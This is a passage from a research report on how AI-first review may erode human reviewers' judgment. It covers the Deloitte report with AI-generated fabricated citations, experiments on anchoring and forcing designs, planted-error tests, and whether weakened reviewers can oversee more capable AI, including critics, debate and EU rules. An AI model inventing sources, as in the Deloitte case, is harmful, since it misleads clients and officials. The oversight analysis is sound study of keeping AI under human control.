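According to a September letter from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte had admitted using generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and had confirmed that the tools probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also acknowledged that it did not follow its own policy on telling clients about AI.

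*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that the corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and that Rudge took this as a confession that an AI had done the core analysis. He argued that nobody could trust the recommendations. The letters support a narrower reading, in which the disclosure refers to the agreed work on computer code and the invented sources came from the citation work. But that account comes from Deloitte, which had reason to play down the problem. Deloitte and the department both stood by the recommendations.

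The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid it. Some accounts give a much larger refund. *How Much Could Replacing Human Expertise With AI Cost You?* (Rastogi, 2025) puts it at $290,000, roughly the whole fee in US dollars.

#### The checks that should have caught it

Someone at Deloitte should have looked up every source and compared the quotation with the court order before the report left the firm. Neither check needs rare expertise. After the errors became public, the department's file included a table listing the footnotes one by one, with notes such as "Unable to find" beside the suspicious ones. It also listed mistakes that a person could easily have made without AI, such as the wrong name for a Senate committee.

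The department had a chance to look more closely before publication. On July 1, its staff sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in eleven footnotes. Those footnotes did not necessarily cite the invented sources. The invented Crawford books had no links, so a check for working links would have missed them.

An AI had helped produce part of Deloitte's work, and the people responsible for checking it did not check it properly. That is different from the mistake this report is mainly about. AI-first review might even have helped, because an AI that looked up each reference could probably have flagged the missing books.

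#### Deskilling, haste or poor process

Rastogi argues that either nobody read the report before Deloitte submitted it or the readers lacked the expertise to recognise invented citations. A lack of expertise would be a loss of skill only if the same people could have recognised such citations a few years earlier, and there is no public evidence about that. It is also unlikely to be the main explanation, because even someone who knows welfare law well may not know every book in the field, which is why reviewers look sources up.

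Deloitte's staff may have been rushed. The department's timetable allowed one day for the department to comment, one for Deloitte to address the comments and one for delivery. But Deloitte had been working on the review for months, and nobody has published how much time its staff had to check references.

Poor process is the best-supported explanation because Deloitte admitted it. Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" in an October letter quoted in *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The head of the department told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, and the partner responsible was reportedly retiring.

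That admission does not explain why people skipped the checks. They may have trusted the AI's citations, assumed that a colleague had checked them, or seen references as a formatting job not worth a senior person's time. The first explanation would be overreliance, but the other two could also have applied if a careless junior had supplied the citations instead of the AI.

Failures like this one are more likely than others to become public, because an outsider can prove that a book does not exist. If Deloitte had based a forecast on sales from a subsidised market, Rudge would have had no such proof.

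## Tests of ways to keep human judgment independent

The best-tested way to protect people's judgment is to have them decide before they see the AI's verdict. This makes them less likely to follow bad advice, but in the main experiments it did not improve their decisions overall. Feedback and questioning have weaker support. Pilots practise flying by hand and airport screeners are tested with planted threats, but there seems to be no published test of either idea in a consultancy. Most of the experiments measured people's performance while they used the AI, so they can't show whether a safeguard prevents deskilling.

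### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

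Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants either chose first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
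| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the correct answers that the AI's mistakes had cost them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%:

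(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 0.72

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

On these rough figures, forcing people to think raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time (5 / 24). The 5-point loss could be partly due to chance, and a firm might accept more small mistakes to avoid one expensive one. Still, forcing people to think becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, unless the firm also values the practice they get.

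Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A consultancy that chose the review tool its managers preferred could therefore end up with the one that encourages the most overreliance.

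Deciding first worked no better than the delay or the button, though an experiment of this size could easily have missed a moderate difference. If all three work equally well, a firm could get the same benefit more cheaply by holding back the AI's report until the manager has had the deck open for a while.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Experts may respond differently from people recruited online. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing them.

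When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. This difference came mostly from less urgent findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the gap was smaller (67% compared with 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answers, those who decided first were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who did not. When the AI was right, they were 94% accurate, compared with 96% for the other group. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91%, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

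The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They protected their judgment by largely ignoring the AI, although the AI was more accurate (94%) than they were. They also rated it as less useful. A manager who has already written that the battery forecast looks sound may be just as reluctant to change that view when the AI's review contradicts it.

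### Doctors who did revise their answers

Doctors in a later trial were much more willing to reconsider. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other worked alone first, then pasted in their answers and received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both.

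| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI from the outset | 85% |

The 3-point gap between the two ways of using the AI was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that matters most to a patient, doctors who had the AI from the start scored about 9 points higher, with a margin of error from 1 to 16 points. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so anchoring on it would usually have helped.

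The doctors who went first scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's answer, and lower in 12. The side-by-side summary may explain why they revised so much more than the radiologists, who saw only flags and confidence scores. But the tasks and AI systems were also very different, so the effect of the format needs to be tested separately.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answers could influence the AI's. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet in 48% of a sample of doctor-first cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when it had not been shown any. A consultancy that wants two independent opinions should therefore run the AI on the deck before giving it the manager's notes.

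In a newer trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors working on difficult kidney cases included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. Doctors rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions, so using the AI too little was a bigger problem in this trial than relying on it too much.

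#### What deciding first would cost a firm

Neither the radiologists nor the doctors took significantly longer when they decided first. The doctors who decided first averaged 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for those who started with the AI. Deciding first would probably add more time at a consultancy. Everyone in both studies had the whole case in front of them, but a manager under AI-first review may open only the flagged slides, and would have to read the other 37 as well to decide first.

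Riva and colleagues propose a compromise that they say is untested. People would make a first attempt without AI only where they are still building competence, because requiring one elsewhere might just slow the work. In a consultancy, new managers could read every deck unaided and experienced managers only a sample. This would help prevent never-skilling, but experienced managers would need enough unaided work to stay in practice.

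### Feedback on how people use the AI

A tool can also leave the AI's help fully available while making people more aware of how they use it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 British adults who practised fractions and then took a six-question test without AI. Most had access to an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request.

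After each practice problem, some participants received "metacognitive feedback", a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding next time. Others instead earned 10 points for a correct answer without substantial help, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full solution. Another group got both the feedback and the point scheme, and a comparison group had no AI.

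| | Asked for the full answer | Score on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and rewards | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and rewards | 10% | 64% |

Averaged across the groups with AI, people who received feedback scored about 5 or 6 points higher than those who did not, or roughly one extra correct answer for every three people. Those who received feedback were just as likely to ask for a full answer at least once, but less likely to ask for another on the next problem. The rewards made people use the assistant less without improving their scores.

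The evidence is fairly weak. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Under a standard two-sided test, the improvement in scores would have fallen just short of statistical significance. People with the unmodified assistant scored only 3 points below those without AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance, so there may have been little harm to prevent. People took the test straight after practice, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasted.

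A review tool could easily give managers similar feedback, for example by telling them that they had accepted twelve clean reports in a row and opened fewer than five slides in each deck. But the participants were practising a skill for a test they knew was coming, and a manager hurrying to a client call may dismiss the message without acting on it.

### Questions in place of answers

Socratic questioning goes further by withholding the AI's conclusion. In a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, people were better at recognising flawed reasoning when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated the explanation directly. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) presents a writing tool built on the same idea. The tool maps the claims in an essay and the reasons for each, checks whether the reasons support the claims, and asks the writer about the weak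 links. It adds a reminder to revise only after the writer has identified the problem.

Hugenroth and colleagues tried the tool on seven people, four of whom used the questioning version. They did not measure whether anyone reasoned better. One participant liked being left to think, while another complained that the chatbot had asked a question whose answer was in the next sentences.

For the battery deck, such a tool might display a question about how sales in a subsidised country support a forecast for a country without subsidies. The manager would still have to work out the answer, which is better practice than reading it. But the question would direct the manager's attention, as the AI's scoring criteria did for the recruiters who used them.

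Giving people a less definite answer does not always help either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care doctors six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI's advice on these cases was poor, and always following its single recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8% of decisions.

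| Type of advice | Decisions with a top-rated treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors who saw a single AI recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although no format differed significantly from having no AI. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to leave doctors more room for their own reasoning. With a single recommendation, doctors sometimes copied bad advice, but they also tended to adjust it to a similar, better treatment. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder. A specific proposal may be easier to challenge than a list of possibilities.

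At MIT Solve, by contrast, screeners followed the AI more when it gave reasons. So a firm can't assume that either a fuller or a vaguer report will protect its managers' judgment, and should test the format it plans to use.

### Scheduled work without AI

Airlines face a similar problem because autopilots do most of the flying. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The regulator based this advice on that analysis rather than on a trial comparing pilots who practised flying by hand with pilots who did not.

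Flying by hand may also exercise the wrong skill, because pilots' mental skills seem to fade faster than their control of the aircraft. A manager would similarly need to practice reading a whole slide deck and judging its argument, because correcting fonts without software would preserve very little judgment.

The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether regular unaided work is enough to maintain skill. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing some procedures without AI, but their unaided detection fell only in Poland. Neither group did the unaided procedures as a deliberate exercise, and better feedback might have made the practice more useful. A consultancy that sets aside one deck in ten for unaided review should therefore tell the manager afterwards what they missed.

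### Planted errors

Airport security does give this kind of feedback. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reacts, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. If not, the message says that the screener missed one. Supervisors also get a record of screeners' performance, which they couldn't get from real threats because those are far too rare.

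Planted threats also address the attention problem that Bainbridge described. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a 2007 follow-up, short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. These were laboratory tasks, so they support the idea behind planted threats but don't measure how many real weapons planted images help screeners find.

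A gun in a suitcase is plainly a threat, but consultants can reasonably disagree about whether a forecast is sound. Even the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each X-ray for Fogliato's study agreed only weakly, so the researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it. For the sepsis cases, a panel of five experts rated every possible treatment before the experiment began.

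A consultancy could borrow both methods. Someone would add a flaw to a copy of an old deck, for example by deleting the footnote about subsidies from a subsidised country's sales figures. Several partners would then judge separately whether the flaw had to be fixed before the deck went to a client, and the firm would use only flaws that nearly all of them considered serious. The firm would also need to count how many sound slides each manager criticised, because a manager who objects to everything will catch every planted error.

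Such a test leaves out the most debatable judgments, which may be the ones clients pay most for. It also cannot cover mistakes that nobody has thought of, as Bainbridge warned about simulators. Using copies of old decks ensures that no planted error reaches a client, but managers will know they are being tested and may read more carefully than usual.

### Training and monitoring in endoscopy

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position on how its members should learn to work with AI. Its six statements are based on expert consensus rather than a trial. A task force drafted them, and specialists voted anonymously in February 2025. All six reached the required 80% agreement in the first round.

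According to the statements, doctors should be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, understand the basic concepts behind it, and have practical training with approved systems. They should also know about automation bias and its opposite, the tendency to dismiss an AI after seeing it make a mistake. Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on the AI. Clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

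Mori and colleagues found too few prospective studies to grade the quality of the evidence in the usual way. They write that there is no established way to eliminate these biases, and that no study in endoscopy or elsewhere had tested training in how to interact with AI. They make no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics. High agreement among experts is a reason to take the advice seriously, but it doesn't show that the training works.

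The advice on monitoring is the most useful to a consultancy because it does not depend on the training succeeding. But it requires a measurement taken before the AI was introduced. A firm that has already adopted AI-first review can no longer get that measurement for its current managers, though it could still test new managers when they join.

### How many documents blind review would take

A firm can monitor its managers by sampling documents for blind review, in which a person judges the work without seeing the AI's report or anyone else's comments. In an invented example, a consultancy produces 2,000 decks a year and saves a copy of each before an AI checks it. It picks 200 at random. Each goes through the usual AI-first review, while a manager from another team reviews the saved copy blind. A partner then decides which objections are serious, without knowing who raised them.

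Suppose AI-first review finds 80 serious flaws, the blind managers find 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The firm learns several things from these numbers:

- The blind managers found 48 of the 80 flaws that AI-first review found, so their catch rate is about 60%.
- AI-first review found 48 of the blind managers' 60, so its catch rate is about 80%.
- The total number of flaws is about 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. The two reviews found 92 between them, so about 8 escaped both.

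Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that a flaw one review finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Some flaws are hard for everyone to find, so the number that both reviews missed is probably higher than 8.

The firm can fix the 12 flaws that only the blind managers found right away, and can expect roughly 108 more like them in the 1,800 decks it did not sample. If most of the 12 are mistaken assumptions, the firm also knows that its AI-first review is weak at catching that kind of flaw.

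Detecting a decline in the managers' own skill takes many more documents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one year to the next at the usual level of statistical significance, the firm needs about this many known flaws in each year:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the managers' catch rates in the two years. The sample contained 80 known flaws in 200 decks, or 0.4 per deck.

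| Fall in the managers' catch rate | Known flaws needed each year | Decks needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 40% | 95 | about 240 |
| From 60% to 50% | 385 | about 960 |
| From 60% to 55% | 1,529 | about 3,820 |

A 10% sample would therefore probably miss all but a very large fall. The firm would have to review almost half of its decks blind to detect a 10-point fall, and it doesn't produce enough decks to detect a 5-point fall.

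Planting errors greatly reduces the time the test takes. With five agreed flaws in each deck, 385 flaws would need 77 decks. A manager who finds one flaw in a deck is more likely to find the others, so the firm should allow for perhaps 110 decks. At three hours each, that is 330 hours a year, compared with 2,880 hours for 960 ordinary decks.

Planted errors also keep the difficulty constant. If the firm's AI starts finding subtler flaws, the blind managers will catch a smaller share of the known flaws even if their skill has not changed. When the planted flaws are equally difficult each time, a fall in the catch rate is more likely to reflect a loss of skill. The firm would still need a comparison group without AI to know whether the AI had caused the loss.

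The results would be too imprecise to screen individual managers reliably. If 55 managers review two decks each, every manager faces ten planted flaws, and the margin of error on an individual catch rate of 60% is about 30 percentage points either way. Riva and colleagues recommend using measures of unaided competence to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals.

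## What weaker reviewers would mean for overseeing more capable AI

If AI-first review weakens the judgment of a consultancy's managers, some of its decks will get worse. The broader concern for AI oversight is that professionals in general could lose practice at judging work, leaving fewer of them able to tell whether an AI has done a job properly as AI takes on more jobs. Good evidence supports parts of this argument, but nobody has tested its conclusion. Critics reply that AI can help people check AI, that a few specialists may be enough, and that testing can replace much of the expert review.

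### The argument, step by step

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of expert work | Strong, especially in software |
| Firms and regulators expect people to check that work | Strong for written policy, weaker for practice |
| Checking it takes expertise | Good, though AI help may replace some of it |
| People gain and keep expertise by doing and reviewing work | Good for practice in general |
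| AI-first review removes enough practice to weaken reviewers | Mixed and indirect |
| Oversight capacity therefore shrinks as the need for it grows | Untested |

The clearest evidence of growth comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to its *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read all those lines.

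That growth would strain oversight even if nobody lost any skill. If engineers spent as many hours on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. This is AI-first review if engineers see Claude's comments before they read a change themselves, but Anthropic does not specify the order.

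Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so Claude can find faults that good programmers overlook. But because the estimate is based only on past incidents, it can't account for bugs that engineers caught at the time but might have missed if Claude's comments had made them less careful.

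Practice seems to make people better at checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. In the first round, individuals working without AI were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, after more practice, workers from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, though some of that gain may have come from weaker workers dropping out. Most participants had worked with some form of AI help between those rounds, which apparently did not stop the pool from improving. This is mildly encouraging, but checking a single sentence against web pages is much simpler than judging a forecast.

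The fifth claim is the weakest link, because the colonoscopy studies disagree and none of them involved AI-first review of documents.

### The "paradox of supervision" at Anthropic

Anthropic has also studied how its own staff feel about supervising AI. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

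| | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with Claude, by staff's own estimate | 28% (a year before) | 59% |
| Productivity gain, by staff's own estimate | 20% (a year before) | 50% |
| Longest run of actions by Claude without human input, on average | 9.8 (February) | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript | 6.2 (February) | 4.1 |

More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, so most still had to supervise Claude closely. One staff member estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of their job.

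The "paradox of supervision" is that people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose those skills by relying on it. One engineer said that fixing a hard bug by hand used to involve reading a lot of unrelated code, which taught them how the whole system worked. Claude now goes straight to the problem, so they learn less. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", which a less experienced person might have accepted.

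Other staff were not worried. One said that Claude still made them think problems through and that they were learning faster. Another accepted that their skills were fading but expected to regain them if needed. A third had lost only minor skills, such as making charts. An engineer objected that the fear of "getting rusty" assumed that coding would one day return to how it was before AI.

That engineer may be right that people will not go back to writing code by hand. But they would still need to judge code, and it is unclear how well someone can do that after years of not writing any. Relying on people to recover lost skills assumes that someone notices the loss in time, and juniors may never have learned those skills. One senior engineer was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought that Claude gave them better answers and that they learned faster.

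The study can't establish who is right because Anthropic did not test anyone's skills or report how many people held each view. The respondents gave their names, worked for the company that sells Claude, and may have been unusually keen on it. In the 2026 update, one employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic picked these quotes, so they don't show how common such experiences are.

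### How AI safety researchers have treated deskilling

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss deskilling as a risk to human autonomy. They note that some researchers expect poorer decision-making skills to make people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors. But they call such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and add that researchers have no good way to measure them.

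Bengio and colleagues are more confident about automation bias. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Firms can act on the first finding. If a manager can accept a clean report with one click but has to write a paragraph to override it, accepting a mistake takes less effort than correcting it.

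When discussing lost skill, Bengio and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study. They give the fall in unaided detection as 6%, but it was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. They also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their critical thinking lower, though this correlation can't show that AI was the cause. One suggested remedy is the "reliance drill", which tests whether staff depend too much on an AI. A deck with planted errors could serve as such a drill.

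In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that the people who build AI have neglected deskilling. They searched for keywords in papers from leading AI conferences and in technical documents for seven developers' models, covering 2022 to 2025. Only 10 of about 18,000 conference papers from 2025 dealt with risks to people's thinking or mental health, and none of the papers they searched was about deskilling.

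Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons. Regulators demand action on other risks, companies have little to gain from telling people to use AI less, and deskilling is harder to see than an offensive image. Researchers can also publish faster on easier problems, and universities tend to follow the industry's agenda. They acknowledge that this list relies heavily on their own perception.

The count may be too low, because a paper can measure overreliance without using the keywords in its title or abstract. Much of the research also appears elsewhere, in medical, economics and psychology journals. The finding is better evidence that AI developers pay little attention to deskilling than that nobody studies it.

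### AI critics that help people check

If an AI critic can point out errors that a person would miss, a less skilled reviewer who uses one might oversee an AI better than an expert working alone.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on faulty code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review, but some were unfamiliar with the particular software involved.

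McAleese and colleagues then tested people working with the critic, on code in which an earlier reviewer had found a clear fault. Some contractors wrote a review from scratch, while others started from one that CriticGPT had filled in. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. They were more complete than the reviews people wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's.

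The people mostly filtered the AI's comments, often deleting them but less often adding their own, much like the developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews. Filtering removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the AI missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person who checked the answer found a serious fault 24% of the time. Without a critique, a second person rated these answers as seriously flawed only 6% of the time. The gap exaggerates how much the critique helped, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

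#### What the AI should show

Later research suggests that it matters what the critic shows people. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences it was least sure of, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people working without AI was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy by

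(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people various kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, while those without help were right 69.3% of the time. When people also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did better if the AI was right but significantly worse if it was wrong. With the evidence alone, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

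Once the workers had more practice, the evidence stopped helping. The full display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without AI. A consultancy might therefore give new managers a tool that finds the subsidy rules and lets them draw the conclusion, but it would need to keep testing whether the tool helped as they improved.

#### Letting two AIs argue

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The share of people who chose the true claim over the false one rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one claim, which could be the false one.

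Debate moved people in the right direction, but their final score was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Jain and colleagues also showed fact-checkers two opposing cases made by AI and found no improvement.

Handing the decision to a weaker AI is not a dependable alternative. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge but may have made Claude Sonnet 4 a less accurate one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which four oversight methods, including debate, all succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

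### Whether a few specialists would be enough

Not every manager needs to be able to judge AI work unaided, as long as somebody can. A consultancy that blind-reviewed 200 decks a year, at three hours each, would need 600 hours, or about a third of one full-time job. A specialist who spent most days reviewing without AI would also get more practice than an ordinary manager gets now. In the fact-checking study, people judged only 15% of the sentences and still improved the overall result.

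The same study shows a risk in letting the AI decide what specialists see. The AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 111 of these mistakes were in the 280 sentences it was unsure of. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences that no person would have checked. Specialists therefore need to check a random sample as well as the cases an AI sends them.

A specialist also needs to know the subject. Someone who has never worked on energy may not think to ask about battery subsidies. If the consultancy serves 20 industries, the 600 hours might be split among 20 people at 30 hours a year each, and they would have to keep their skills up in some other way. The firm also needs future specialists, and people traditionally became specialists by doing the junior work that AI now does. A small group could work well, but only if the firm trains it deliberately.

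### Whether testing can replace expert judgment

When an AI is better than experts at a task, an expert who overrules it may make the result worse. Doctors who used AI in the diagnosis trials generally scored lower than the AI alone. A firm could therefore test an AI reviewer on cases with known answers, as a laboratory tests an instrument, and not worry about whether its managers could do the job unaided.

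Weaker reviewers can oversee more capable AI well when the result is easy to check. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a small program and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing fixed tests. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A reviewer who programs less well than Claude can still confirm that the new version is faster and passes the tests.

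But people still have to choose the right test. In another Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and scored far higher than two human researchers had. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which Anthropic could not have learned from the score alone. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that tests before release often fail to predict how an AI will behave in real use.

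Professional judgments are often harder to test than programs, partly because feedback on judgments such as the battery forecast arrives so late. A firm could test its AI reviewer on old decks with misleading subsidised sales, but only if someone there already knows that subsidies matter. Jain and colleagues also relied on careful human raters for the answers they used to score their AI.

Better testing would therefore change the skills a firm needs more than it would remove the need for skill. The firm could manage with fewer people to spot inconsistent growth rates, but it would still need some who know what makes a good forecast. Jain and colleagues add that people's values change, so AI developers will have to keep asking people what they want.

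### What EU law requires of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to assign competent people to oversee AI. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system.

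Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness alone may achieve little, since earlier research found that training and instructions did not prevent this bias.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The authority requirement is valuable because a manager who notices an error offers little protection without the power to overrule the AI.

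Neither article specifies how to measure competence. They also don't require overseers to show that they can do the task without AI, or to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart proves they have competent oversight.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But both people start from the system's match, so neither reaches an independent judgment.

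Most AI-first review of consulting decks would probably fall outside these rules, because a tool that finds inconsistent figures makes no decision about a person. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that routine tools can be outside the rules unless their output materially affects someone's rights or prospects. Systems intended to evaluate workers' performance count as high-risk, so a consultancy that used an AI's scores to decide which analysts to promote would probably have to comply.

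No firm has to meet these high-risk requirements yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.
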